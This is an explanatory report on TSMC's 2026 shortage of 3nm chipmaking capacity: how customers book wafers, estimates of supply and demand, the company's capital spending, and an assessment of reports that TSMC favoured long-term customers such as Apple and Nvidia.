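# TSMC's reported preference for long-term customers such as Apple and Nvidia in allocating scarce 3nm capacity

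## How advanced chips are ordered and made

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. In 2026 its customers wanted more 3nm-generation chips than it could make. In late March the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes reported that these chips were going mainly to long-term customers such as Apple and Nvidia. Three weeks later, on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chairman C.C. Wei told analysts that TSMC does not "play favorites among our customers". Some analysts instead think TSMC puts AI chips first, whoever orders them.

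The dispute is about allocation, which is how a foundry divides its capacity among customers who together want more than it has. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what customers buy from a foundry and how early they have to request it.

TSMC was founded in 1987 and is based in Hsinchu, Taiwan. It sells no chips under its own name and so, according to its 2025 annual report, never competes with its customers. In 2025 it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers, many of them chip designers with no factories, such as Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists only two competitors at the leading edge. One is Samsung Foundry, part of the South Korean electronics group that also makes memory chips and phones. The other is Intel Foundry, the manufacturing arm of the American processor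 maker Intel, which itself has TSMC make some of its PC processors on 3nm.

### From design to delivery

A designer starts by choosing a node, one generation of a foundry's manufacturing technology. The choice comes early. In January, on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company now works with customers at least two to three years ahead because the processes have become so complex.

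The designer then fits the chip to that node. The foundry supplies a process design kit, a set of files that describe the transistors and wires the node can produce. It also supplies design rules, which set limits such as how narrow a wire may be and how close it may lie to the next one. Software checks the whole layout against these rules. Rather than draw a modern chip entirely from scratch, designers license ready-made blocks (called IP, for intellectual property), such as memory arrays or the circuits that talk to other chips. Each version of a block is built for a particular node. According to its annual report, TSMC had given customers around 4,000 design kits and more than 58,000 technology files by the end of 2025, and its library held about 93,000 titles. These cover processes from decades-old ones to nodes that have not yet reached volume production.

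When the layout is finished, the designer hands it over to the foundry, a step called tape-out. The tape-out data are used to make the masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. A mistake found after this point can mean new masks and months of delay, so designers often make test chips first. The foundry runs a small number of wafers and the customer checks the chips that come back. Volume production begins to ramp up only after that. In January, Wei estimated that a customer needs two to three years of preparation before it can design its product on an advanced node, then one to two years to ramp up once the product is approved. For one of TSMC's 3nm processes, the first customer tape-out came in 2025, and TSMC expected volume production in 2026.

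A wafer is a silicon disc 300 mm across, on which the fab (the chip factory) builds many copies of a chip layer by layer, a process that takes months. For example, Chiam and colleagues report that wafers for Amazon's Trainium3, an AI accelerator (a chip for training and running AI models), began entering production in early 2026 in preparation for a large rise in output in the second half of the year.

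The number of chips that fit on a wafer depends on their size. A wafer with an area of about 70,700 square millimeters has room for at most about 700 chips of 100 square millimeters, roughly the size of a phone processor, but fewer than 90 of 800 square millimeters, which is closer to a large AI chip. Losses at the round edge and from defects lower both numbers, and each defect wastes more of the wafer when the chips are large. Two customers with the same number of wafers can therefore get very different numbers of chips.

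Finished wafers go on to packaging and testing. A phone processor goes into a compact package, often with memory stacked on top. An AI accelerator usually needs advanced packaging, which joins several chips and stacks of fast memory into one unit; TSMC's main method is CoWoS. The wafers and the packaging can come from different companies. Chiam and colleagues note that the packaging firms ASE and Amkor have taken on CoWoS work, that Nvidia once went to Amkor to package chips for China, and that Intel sells a rival method. A customer short of packaging can therefore turn to another supplier, at least in principle, but it still needs the wafers and, for an accelerator, the memory.

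### What "3nm" means

"3nm" is a brand name for a generation of chip technology, and nothing on the chip has to measure three nanometers. Such labels, called node names, once referred to the minimum length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches the current on and off. Philip Wong of TSMC called that measure "all but obsolete" in a 2020 abstract quoted by the design-software company Cadence. In a 2019 conference talk reported by DV Hardware, he compared node numbers to the model names of cars. A smaller number does mean a newer generation, normally with more transistors in the same area and lower power use for the same work, but Samsung's 3nm need not match TSMC's.

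TSMC's 3nm, or N3, is a family of processes that differ largely in their use of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns on a chip with light of very short wavelength. EUV steps are expensive. The first version, known in the trade as N3B, needed up to 25 EUV layers, according to estimates in AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution*, and TSMC exposed some of them twice to pack the transistors more tightly. SemiAnalysis counted almost twice as many EUV layers in N3B as in the 5nm generation. N3B also had trouble with yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Only early adopters were likely to use it, and only for selected products, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Kicks Off 3nm Production*.

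For N3E, TSMC removed some EUV layers and dropped the double exposures, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's third generation 3nm node on track* explains. This made wafers cheaper and raised yields, but reduced density. Byrne's *N3E Will Be TSMC's Main 3nm Node* therefore describes it as the mainstream process for the customers who follow the early adopters.

N3P, in production since late 2024, is a slight optical shrink of N3E. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm update* (2025) reports that N3P is 5 percent faster than N3E or uses 5 to 10 percent less power, and is about 4 percent denser. These gains are modest, but N3P keeps N3E's design rules and IP, so designers can get them without starting again. Nvidia's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3 use N3P, while Google's TPU v7 uses N3E. TSMC also lists N3X, for very fast processors, and N3C, a simplified process meant to cost less. When analysts and reporters write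 about "3nm capacity", they generally mean the whole N3 family.

### How customers book capacity

Capacity is the number of wafers a foundry can process in a given time, usually counted per month for a single node. TSMC publishes only a company-wide figure. Its annual report gives 17 to 18 million wafers a year for both 2025 and 2026, counting smaller wafers from older lines as 12-inch (300 mm) equivalents. TSMC shipped 15.0 million in 2025, or about 1.25 million a month.

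None of this shows how many 3nm wafers TSMC makes, since the company-wide total can stay the same while TSMC converts 5nm tools to 3nm work. The closest official indicator is 3nm's share of wafer revenue, which was 24 percent in 2025 and 30 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Its share of wafers must be smaller, because a 3nm wafer sells for more than the average one. Monthly 3nm capacity figures in the press are therefore estimates from analysts' models or unnamed people in the supply chain.

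Customers reserve their part of this capacity in stages. Long before ordering, they show TSMC their product plans and forecast how many wafers they will want. Wei said on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company has "a very good idea" of its customers' roadmaps for several years ahead. According to Wei, each customer is truthful about its own demand, but the forecasts add up to too much because chief executives are aggressive. TSMC therefore also asks its customers' customers, mainly the big cloud companies, about demand and checks the progress of their data centers.

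A purchase commitment is firmer than a forecast because it obliges the customer to pay for a stated volume. But according to TSMC's annual report for 2024, as quoted by the newsletter TechSoda, foundry customers generally do not order a particular product far in advance because designs change too fast. Prices also appear to be negotiated yearly, around the turn of the year. An analyst referred to this negotiation on the January call, and TSMC's finance chief did not dispute it.

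Some customers prepaid a total of NT$291.1 billion in 2024 to secure future capacity, TechSoda reports. That is about US$9 billion at that year's exchange rate, or a tenth of TSMC's revenue for the year. Prepayment matters to the debate over whether TSMC favors long-term customers because it gives a customer a claim on capacity based on cash, which a young company with rich backers can provide as well as an old one. It does not replace the years of shared planning, though, because a customer gains very little by paying for capacity on a node it has not designed a chip for.

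TSMC publishes its revenue by node and by type of product. It must also disclose each customer that accounts for 10 percent or more of revenue, but it identifies them only by letter. Customer A accounted for 19 percent of revenue in 2025, up from 12 percent in 2024, and Customer B for 17 percent, down from 22 percent. These shares cover all of TSMC's sales, including packaging and older nodes, so they don't show who received 3nm wafers.

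TSMC does not publish what any customer has reserved, what it prepaid, what it pays per wafer or how a shortage affects its place in the queue. Company rules restrict each customer's production data to authorized staff. Even the general level of prices is disputed. SemiAnalysis rejected a DigiTimes figure of $20,000 for a wafer and instead offered a rumor that N3E cost about 35 percent more than 5nm. Unless one of the companies has disclosed it, any figure for Apple's or Nvidia's share of 3nm capacity comes from a leak, a model or an inference.

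### Why a design cannot simply move

Chip designers who cannot get enough capacity from one foundry can switch to another only slowly. Design rules are specific to one foundry's node. A layout that passes every check at TSMC will break Samsung's rules in many places, and the transistors behave differently, so engineers have to redo the work on speed and power as well. Every licensed block needs a counterpart for the new process, which may not have been designed yet. The chip then needs new test chips, a second tape-out with its own masks, and another round of approval. The architecture, the plan of what the chip does, carries over, but redoing the rest is likely to take more than a year.

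Wei gives a higher figure of about five years for a chip designer to learn the technology, try it out on test chips, prepare capacity with the foundry and then raise production. On the July call, an analyst asked how TSMC would meet competition from Samsung, which had large profits from memory, and from Intel, which had the support of the US government. Wei replied that choosing a technology and ramping it up is "not buying milk from 7-Eleven", a line he credited to a customer. The comparison implies that a chip designer can't switch foundries as easily as a shopper can switch stores.

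Wei was answering a question about losing business, so he had an incentive to make leaving sound hard. The five-year figure also applies to a customer that starts from nothing. The January figures add up to between three and five years, and a designer that already knows the other foundry's process could be quicker. A company can also use both foundries if it is willing to pay for much of the engineering twice. Chiam and colleagues report that Tesla has placed its AI5 and AI6 chips with both Samsung and TSMC.

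Even so, a company that learned in spring 2026 that it would get fewer 3nm wafers than planned could not make up the difference at Samsung or Intel that year unless it had begun designing for one of them well before. Moving a design between TSMC's N3E and N3P processes is far easier, but both use the same scarce 3nm capacity.

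## How short 3nm capacity is, and why more could not be added quickly

Before 2026, chips for phones and PCs took up most of TSMC's 3nm capacity. Apple used 3nm for its iPhone and Mac processors, Qualcomm and MediaTek for the chips they sell to other phone makers, and Intel for two generations of PC processors. Nvidia's AI accelerators still used the older 5nm generation. In 2026, nearly every large accelerator program was using 3nm, and each also needed other 3nm chips.

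### Who wants 3nm wafers

Nvidia is adding the most demand for N3 as it moves from its Blackwell accelerators to Rubin. Chiam and colleagues still expect Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026, because Blackwell has a more mature supply chain. Google started earlier, with its own accelerator, TPU v7, in production on N3 in 2025. It is raising output steeply in 2026, for itself and for outside customers such as the AI company Anthropic. The next TPU generation will stay on N3. Amazon's Trainium3 adds another large order, and Meta's in-house accelerator adds a much smaller one. AMD already uses N3 for its MI350X. In its next series, the MI400, the main computing chips move to 2nm, but supporting chips in the same package remain on N3.

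AI accelerators depend on other chips that also use 3nm capacity. Nvidia pairs Rubin with a server processor called Vera, which is made entirely on N3P. The switches that connect accelerators to one another use N3 as well, and so do the signal processors in the newest optical links. On TSMC's April call, Wei said 3nm was also used for cars, connected devices and the base layer of the memory stacks that sit beside an accelerator. By July he also cited ordinary server processors. AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps instead of answering one question, need more of these processors, and Wei said nearly all the companies designing them are TSMC customers.

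In March, Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026, counting accelerators, the processors beside them and networking chips. Most of the rest goes to phones and PCs. They put AI's share at 86 percent for 2027. Part of the increase is because phone makers had planned to move to 2nm anyway.

If the share of N3 output going to non-AI customers falls from about 40 percent to 14 percent, total output would have to nearly triple for them to receive as many wafers as before. If output grew by 50 percent, they would receive about half as many.

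These percentages come from models that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. Nobody outside TSMC can check them, because TSMC does not break down its 3nm revenue by type of product. The AI share also depends on what counts as AI. Wei told analysts in April that TSMC cannot tell processors for conventional servers from those for AI servers, so it leaves both out of its AI revenue figure. SemiAnalysis's AI share would be lower on TSMC's definition.

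### How many wafers there are

Press reports have put TSMC's 3nm capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month. TSMC has not confirmed these figures, which may describe a peak late in the year rather than an average.

Chiam and colleagues count 437,000 N3 wafers for smartphones in 2026, which are part of the roughly 40 percent of N3 output that does not go to AI. If phones took that whole share, N3 output for the year would be about 1.1 million wafers, or 90,000 a month. PC processors take some of it, so the true total must be higher, though the published figures don't show by how much.

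TSMC's revenue is more consistent with the press figure. The table shows 3nm's share of wafer revenue multiplied by total revenue for each quarter. The inputs come from TSMC's April and July calls and, for the third quarter, from *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language report that includes a transcript of the October call. The results are upper limits because total revenue also includes packaging and masks.

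| Quarter of 2026 | 3nm share of wafer revenue | Total revenue | 3nm revenue, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25% | $35.9 billion | $9.0 billion |
| Second | 30% | $40.2 billion | $12.1 billion |
| Third | 33% | $46.7 billion | $15.4 billion |

The nine-month total of about $36 billion comes to between $23,000 and $25,000 a wafer at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month. At 90,000 a month, it would be about $45,000 a wafer, more than double the $20,000 that DigiTimes once reported. The press range therefore looks roughly right, although this calculation can't confirm the exact figure.

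The table also shows that 3nm revenue rose by about 70 percent between the first quarter and the third, despite the shortage. Higher prices or a different mix of products may account for some of that, but probably not for most of it, so TSMC must have shipped considerably more 3nm wafers in the summer than in the winter. Customers were still short because demand grew even faster. Phones can't explain the second-quarter increase in 3nm revenue, since TSMC's smartphone revenue fell 4 percent that quarter.

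It is unclear how far demand exceeds supply. On TSMC's July call, a Deutsche Bank analyst said he and his colleagues assumed demand for 3nm and newer nodes was 30 to 50 percent above what TSMC could supply, and asked whether the true figure was much larger. Wei declined to give a number and said only that "the gap is very big". *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that in October Wei said the gap was still large and that he could not judge whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC kept expanding.

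Any such gap probably includes some order inflation, because customers who expect to receive only part of what they request have a reason to request more. Wei's remark that his customers' honest forecasts add up to too much also suggests this. The shortage implied by requests is therefore likely to be larger than the shortage of chips that customers could use.

### How many accelerators a phone wafer could become

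With every line full, the quickest way to get more wafers for AI is for other customers to order fewer. Chiam and colleagues thought in March that phone makers might do so. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek had ordered on the assumption that phone sales would grow by a few percent in 2026, but memory prices were pushing up the cost of handsets, and SemiAnalysis saw signs of a decline of more than 10 percent instead. Wei was less sure that this would free much capacity. He agreed in April that cheaper phones and PCs were selling less well, but said high-end phones "continue to do better", and those are the phones that use N3.

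SemiAnalysis calculated that moving 5 percent of the year's 437,000 phone wafers to AI would allow about 100,000 more Rubin GPUs or 300,000 more TPU v7s. Moving 25 percent would allow about 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPUs. That larger shift is about 109,000 wafers, which works out to roughly 6 Rubins or 14 TPUs per wafer.

Six is a surprisingly low number. A standard formula estimates how many whole chips fit on a round wafer:

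N = πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one chip. The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's, and the second subtracts the chips cut off by the round edge. For a 300 mm wafer and a chip of 800 square millimeters, about as large as Rubin's main chips, the formula gives 88 minus 24, or roughly 65. Each Rubin contains two such chips, so one wafer provides enough for about 32 Rubins before any losses, five times SemiAnalysis's figure.

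Chiam and colleagues do not state the chip size or yield they assumed, so any explanation is a guess. Defects must account for part of the gap. A common approximation for the share of working chips is e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D is the average number of defects per unit area. With 0.2 defects per square centimeter, only about 20 percent of the 800 mm² chips would work. That would mean 6 to 7 Rubins per wafer and would explain the whole gap. But that defect rate seems high for a process family in its fourth year of volume production, and designers can often sell a large chip with a damaged part switched off. With half as many defects, the same wafer would yield 14 or 15 Rubins.

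SemiAnalysis may also have included, in the wafer count for each Rubin GPU, a share of the N3 wafers needed for Vera processors and network switches. Or it may have counted only GPUs that Nvidia could finish by the end of 2026, since a wafer started in the autumn becomes a product the following year.

How much a weak phone market could ease the shortage depends on the number of Rubins per wafer. A quarter of phone wafers, or 109,000, would yield 0.7 million accelerators at 6 Rubins per wafer and 1.6 million at 15. The loss to phone makers is easier to estimate. The same formula puts about 640 chips of 100 square millimeters on a wafer, so they would give up around 70 million phone processors.

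The extra accelerators would also need memory and packaging. Chiam and colleagues judged in March that packaging was becoming easier to get. By July, Wei was calling TSMC's packaging capacity so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and he welcomed competitors who could take on some of the work.

### Why output could not rise faster

A new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. Wei repeated this timetable several times on the April call, saying there were "no shortcuts". TSMC can install tools only in a cleanroom, a hall with filtered air and tightly controlled temperature and vibration. Chiam and colleagues say TSMC could not start more N3 wafers because it was short of cleanroom space. They expect cleanroom space to fall short of demand for two years from March 2026.

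TSMC's usual way of planning made it harder to find space for more 3nm production. Wei said in April that the company normally adds no capacity to a node once that node has reached its target, and that it reserves land in Taiwan for the newest node, whose engineers need to be near the research teams. When demand for 3nm surged, that land was going to 2nm, the newest node, which entered volume production at the end of 2025. TSMC plans to more than double its annual 2nm capacity in 2027.

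That left TSMC to get more from its existing fabs. It is converting 5nm tools in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, to 3nm work. Many machines can serve both generations, so converting them takes less time than building a new fab. But each conversion reduces 5nm capacity, which Nvidia's Blackwell still depends on. TSMC's revenue figures do not yet show a squeeze on 5nm. Its share of wafer revenue fell from 36 to 28 percent between the first and third quarters, but total revenue grew enough to keep 5nm revenue near $13 billion a quarter.

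TSMC also moves work between its 7nm, 5nm and 3nm lines. Chiam and colleagues report that it processes some layers of N3 wafers at other fabs, and they expect N3 lines to run above 100 percent of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. TSMC is closing two old fabs that process smaller wafers and will use the space to support leading-edge production. In October, Wei confirmed talks about using capacity at Terafab, the chip factory project of Elon Musk's companies, on the condition that TSMC runs the plant.

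Larger additions come from new 3nm fabs. TSMC announced three in April and a fourth in October.

| 3nm fab | Volume production, as of April 2026 | Volume production, as of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, new fab | First half of 2027 | First half of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | Not yet announced | First half of 2028 |
| Arizona, second fab | Second half of 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 |
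| Japan, second fab | 2028 | 2028 |

None of the new fabs will produce in volume in 2026. The first Tainan fab will add capacity in 2027, but if it takes the usual one to two years to ramp up, most of its output will arrive in 2028 or later. Wei said in April that he expected supply to remain very tight in 2027. In the meantime, as Chiam and colleagues note, one customer can get more N3 wafers only if another gives some up.

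TSMC announced the first Tainan fab in April 2026 and the additional one in October. Each is due to start volume production within about 20 months of its announcement, although Wei allows two to three years for construction alone. Work on the sites had probably begun before TSMC announced them, perhaps for another node. The Arizona fab was already standing when TSMC presented it as part of the 3nm plan, and in Japan the company assigned 3nm to a fab it had already planned. TSMC seems to have expanded N3 fastest by using buildings meant for something else, which helps 3nm customers but leaves less space for whichever node would have used them.

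### Whether TSMC could have avoided the shortage

Chiam and colleagues write that TSMC was "caught flat-footed", and they point to its capital spending on fabs and tools. The build-out of AI computing began in late 2022, after the release of ChatGPT, but TSMC's spending did not exceed its earlier record until 2025.

TSMC's own spending totals fit this account. On the April call, a Morgan Stanley analyst recalled that TSMC had announced a three-year, $100 billion spending plan in 2021, during the pandemic chip boom. Finance chief Wendell Huang then said the company had spent $101 billion from 2023 to 2025. TSMC therefore spent almost the same amount in the first three years of the AI boom as it had planned to spend during the previous boom.

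TSMC held $106 billion in cash and securities at the end of March 2026, so it was not short of money. Huang told analysts in April that revenue had grown faster than capital spending in recent years and that TSMC expected this to continue if it did its job right. Holding investment to a steady share of revenue is sensible for a company that must fill its fabs for years after paying for them. In a shortage, though, it also means that capacity grows after revenue does, which is later than customers want.

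Wei says capacity is expensive and forecasts are unreliable. In July, he said of TSMC's judgment, "Might not be correct, but we did carefully." By October, according to 张, the company was sending its own teams to inspect building progress and power supply at American data centers.

He also has a reasonable case about the past. If TSMC had approved an extra 3nm fab in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, the building would have been ready between early 2025 and early 2026 by Wei's timetable. It would have reached full output between early 2026 and early 2028. Only a decision that early could have added many wafers in 2026. At the time, N3's customers were phone and PC makers, and its first version was expensive and had poor yields. Few people would have recommended a second round of investment in it. Outsiders badly underestimated demand even much later. Chiam and colleagues report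 that expectations for Google's 2026 capital spending have roughly doubled.

The defense is weaker for 2024. A fab approved that January would have been ready between early 2026 and early 2027, in time to help with the worse shortage that SemiAnalysis expects in 2027. By 2024, TSMC must also have known from early planning with customers, as outsiders did not, that Rubin, Trainium3 and the new TPUs would all move to N3 at about the same time, though it could not know how many of each its customers would want. TSMC could also have built cleanrooms early and ordered the tools later, which would have been fairly cheap insurance because tools make up most of the cost of a modern fab. A JPMorgan analyst raised this option in April, and Wei replied that TSMC was speeding up both cleanrooms and tools.

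TSMC's incentives may have contributed to the shortage. TSMC loses money directly on an empty fab, but if it builds too few, the losses fall mostly on its customers, who miss out on sales. TSMC repeatedly lists high use of its capacity among the reasons for its rising profit margin. It does risk frustrated customers helping a competitor grow, and Wei's account of how much this matters has changed. In April he said that TSMC plans capacity around its customers' demand and not because of competitors. Asked a similar question in July, he said that competition was "number one" among the things TSMC considers.

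None of this proves that TSMC deliberately kept capacity short. To prevent the 2026 shortage, it would probably have had to make a bet that almost nobody was making in early 2023, though it could have eased supply in 2027 by spending more in 2024.

TSMC is spending much more now. In January, it set a 2026 capital budget of $52 billion to $56 billion. In April it pointed to the top of that range, and in July it raised the range to $60 billion to $64 billion, of which 70 to 80 percent is for advanced processes. Wei gave rising demand as the first reason for the increase and higher tool prices as the second, so the increase buys less than it appears to. In October, TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth to 44 percent but left the budget unchanged, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). It has given no figure for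 2027. According to 张, analysts' forecasts average $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion.

### The toolmakers

Higher spending adds capacity only if toolmakers can deliver the machines, and TSMC's statements about tool supply changed during 2026. In April, Wei said he was very happy with his suppliers' support. In July, Huang said that thanks to early planning with toolmakers "we do not foresee any bottlenecks to our capacity expansion plans". In October, he again cited early planning but acknowledged that the supply of tools was tight.

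On December 4, Apple's executive chair Tim Cook and the chief executives of AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm attended the groundbreaking of TSMC's fifth Arizona fab, according to Deutscher (2026), in *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*. Wei told his customers there that he had no more wafers to give them. 三立新聞網's *沒多餘晶圓了！魏哲家點名3大設備商高層「台積電晶圓不夠去找他們要」* (2026) quotes him as saying that TSMC had invited its equipment suppliers because they had not supplied enough tools. He pointed out executives from ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research, and told customers to remember their faces and complain to them. A few minutes later, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, replied that she could not leave the stage without asking for more wafers, as 凤凰网's *台积电美国第五座晶圆厂奠基* (2026) reports.

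Wei also joked that every meeting with the president cost him another $100 billion. Deutscher reported that sum as a new investment, but according to 凤凰网, TSMC clarified that it was the pledge already made in July and that the total for Arizona remains $265 billion. No one at the ceremony promised additional 3nm wafers for the next year or two.

The joke is weak evidence, because it was made at a ceremony and the speaker was blaming the guests. But it continues the change in tone from July to October, and TSMC's spending is consistent with late tool deliveries. The company spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026. To reach the bottom of its budget, it would need to spend $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, well above the $15.7 billion it spent in its highest quarter so far that year. Either late deliveries or bills that happen to fall due in December would produce this pattern.

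The construction dates suggest that the supply of chipmaking tools was not holding up the expansion. Between April and October, TSMC delayed none of its new 3nm fabs and slightly advanced the schedule for the one in Arizona. Crews were already installing tools there, so a supply problem should have delayed that fab first.

Cleanrooms and tools can both be scarce, at different sites or at different times. Even if tools were scarce, TSMC may still have planned too cautiously, because toolmakers plan production around chipmakers' forecasts and TSMC is one of their largest customers. An analyst noted on the July call that ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, had just announced an expansion of its EUV capacity for 2028. If TSMC had forecast higher demand in 2023 or 2024, its suppliers would have had reason to expand sooner.

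## The report that long-term customers come first

The best-known account of how TSMC divided its scarce 3nm wafers comes from DigiTimes. The usual summary of it, that 3nm chips were going mainly to long-term customers such as Apple and Nvidia, combines what DigiTimes wrote with what another site added.

### What DigiTimes published

DigiTimes published *TSMC prioritises AI, core clients; 3nm capacity remains constrained* on March 27, 2026, a date confirmed by its headline list, *TSMC updates*. Only the first sentence is outside the paywall, so most of the story reached the public through other sites. That sentence cites "IC design houses" (chip designers) as saying that cloud AI was tightening the supply of advanced chips and that 3nm was the most constrained segment at the end of the first quarter. It does not mention who was getting the wafers.

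The PC hardware site Wccftech retold the article the same day in *TSMC's 3nm Chip Capacity Has Become So Constrained* (2026). On March 30, TechNode, an English-language site about Chinese technology, published a shorter version taken from the Chinese site TechWeb.

| Part of the story | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 3nm is the tightest part of TSMC's supply | DigiTimes, citing unnamed chip designers |
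| TSMC puts "AI, core clients" first | DigiTimes, in its headline |
| The customers who come first are "long-term" and "loyal" | Wccftech, paraphrasing DigiTimes |
| Apple and Nvidia benefit most | Wccftech, as its own inference |
| The shortage disrupts product plans, and companies hesitate to accept orders | TechNode, via TechWeb |

Wccftech directly quotes one passage from DigiTimes, about rising prices, the difficulty of winning business without capacity, and how procurement and allocation had become the biggest operational challenge. The passage doesn't mention loyalty. TechNode makes almost the same point about procurement, so both sites probably drew on the same text. But Wccftech says companies struggle to win business, while TechNode says they are reluctant to take it. These look like two translations of one Chinese sentence, and "core" and "long-term, loyal" could also be translations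 of a single Chinese phrase.

DigiTimes publishes in Chinese, but no open copy of a Chinese original has surfaced, so it is unknown whether DigiTimes itself named Apple and Nvidia on March 27. Wccftech wrote only that the two were "likely" among the biggest beneficiaries. TechNode mentioned neither company, but named Amazon and Microsoft among those scrambling for capacity.

DigiTimes has named the two companies together at other times. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) cited supply chain sources who said that Nvidia and Apple continued to dominate TSMC's advanced processes and packaging. Naming them is therefore a fair reading of DigiTimes's coverage over the year, even if the March article did not name them.

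Wccftech's stronger claims are harder to defend. Its headline says loyal customers are "getting priority", but its text says that *only* those customers are receiving their products and that Apple and Nvidia have "exclusive access to production lines". TSMC was also making 3nm chips for Google, Amazon, AMD and Intel at the time. Three days before the article appeared, Arm, a company known for licensing processor designs, announced its first mass-produced chip, a data center processor built on TSMC's 3nm process. Arm has worked with TSMC for many years as a supplier of designs, but it had no history of buying wafers for its own products.

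The retellings also dropped "AI" from the DigiTimes headline's phrase "AI, core clients". A comma in a headline usually stands for "and", so the phrase describes two groups. Nvidia belongs to both. Apple is a core client whose main products are phones and computers, while a young company with an AI accelerator would qualify only under "AI". The headline does not rank the two groups, so it supports the view that AI chips come first about as well as the view that long-term customers do.

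### What the chip designers could know

Chip designers are well placed to describe the shortage because they know how many wafers they requested, how many TSMC offered and what reasons its sales staff gave. Their account also has on-the-record support. On March 24, TrendForce's *Broadcom Reportedly Flags TSMC Capacity as 2026 Bottleneck* (2026) relayed a Reuters interview in which Natarajan Ramachandran, a product marketing director at the chip designer Broadcom, said that TSMC was approaching the limits of its capacity.

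Chip designers whose orders were cut know how much they lost, but they know much less about who got those wafers. A designer cannot look up what Apple requested or received and can only infer it from its own cut, rivals' product launches and talk among suppliers. If several designers tell a reporter that core clients come first, they may be repeating the same talk.

They also have reasons to slant their accounts. A public complaint puts pressure on TSMC, and a designer who misses a sales target would rather blame favoritism than a poor forecast. A designer with plenty of wafers, however, gains by presenting itself as one of TSMC's core clients. In August, DigiTimes's *雲端AI晶片不只技術還要有搶產能本事* (2026) cited designers who said that customers now choose a chip supplier partly on whether it can get enough stable capacity. Because the designers are unnamed, readers cannot tell which kind DigiTimes spoke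 to.

DigiTimes's other articles don't consistently point to loyalty as the explanation either. In January, Wang reported in *Nvidia challenges Apple's longtime TSMC priority* that Apple was losing the preferential access it had held for more than a decade, as power shifted toward Nvidia and other HPC customers. An April DigiTimes article described "major customers" competing for 3nm. The January and March reports can both be true if Apple lost first place but stayed ahead of most others. Still, if Apple's preferential access can fade within a year or two of an AI boom, a long history with TSMC gives limited protection.

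The March article is therefore good evidence that 3nm capacity was scarce and fair evidence that chip designers believed TSMC was putting some customers first, but weak evidence of the rule TSMC was using to allocate it.

### Why serving old customers first can be good business

TSMC could have commercial reasons, apart from gratitude, to serve its long-term customers first. It builds fabs based on customers' forecasts, and it can compare an old customer's past forecasts with what that customer went on to buy. For a new customer it has only the forecast, and during a shortage every customer has a reason to exaggerate. Late cancellations are also costly, because half-finished wafers carry one customer's design and TSMC cannot sell them to anyone else.

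Reliable forecasts matter more for planning a fab than for dividing this month's wafers, because during a shortage TSMC can quickly fill a slot that a customer gives up before production starts. But the way TSMC divides wafers can affect the forecasts it later uses for planning. A customer that forecast accurately in 2023 and still had its allocation cut deeply in 2026 would have little reason to be accurate again.

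Long-term customers have also helped to make new nodes usable. The early adopters of 3nm paid for wafers while TSMC worked on the first version's problems. In its history of the partnership between Apple and TSMC, SemiAnalysis counts four customers in 2020 and 45 in 2025 at Fab 18, the Tainan site where TSMC makes 5nm and 3nm chips. Most of those 45 arrived after others had taken the early risk. Before Nvidia launched its Hopper accelerators in 2022, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had worked with TSMC on very large chips and was by far the biggest buyer of the packaging that joins them to memory.

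Long commitments make such investments safer. SemiAnalysis puts Apple's manufacturing purchase obligations at $56.2 billion in 2025, up from $8.7 billion in 2010, though TSMC's share is smaller because the total isn't limited to chips. It also estimates that Apple needed about 130,000 wafers a month in 2025, roughly a tenth of what TSMC shipped. Few companies could commit to order that many wafers from a new fab before it opened.

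Long-term customers are also likely to keep buying if the AI boom fades. Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage* points out that Apple buys chips for phones, Macs and accessories, while Nvidia concentrates on huge numbers of wafers at or near the leading edge. Culpium expects Apple's wider range of chips to keep it important to TSMC for at least another decade, although Apple may have to fight for capacity over the next year or two.

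A rough calculation shows how much sales after the shortage could matter. Suppose a newcomer would bring TSMC 20 percent more profit than an old customer on the same wafers during a two-year shortage. Switching would earn TSMC an extra 0.4 of a year's normal profit on that capacity. Suppose also that the old customer would have kept buying for ten years after the shortage. If it left in anger and TSMC found no replacement, TSMC would lose ten years' profit. Switching would then be profitable only if the chance of that loss were below 4 percent.

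The result depends heavily on how much of the empty capacity TSMC could refill. If it could refill three quarters, the threshold would rise to 16 percent, and if AI demand stayed strong enough to refill all of it, TSMC would lose nothing by switching away from old customers. Those customers also can't change foundries quickly. The case for serving them first is therefore strongest if TSMC expects the boom to end, and Wei's caution about customers' forecasts suggests that TSMC at least takes that possibility seriously.

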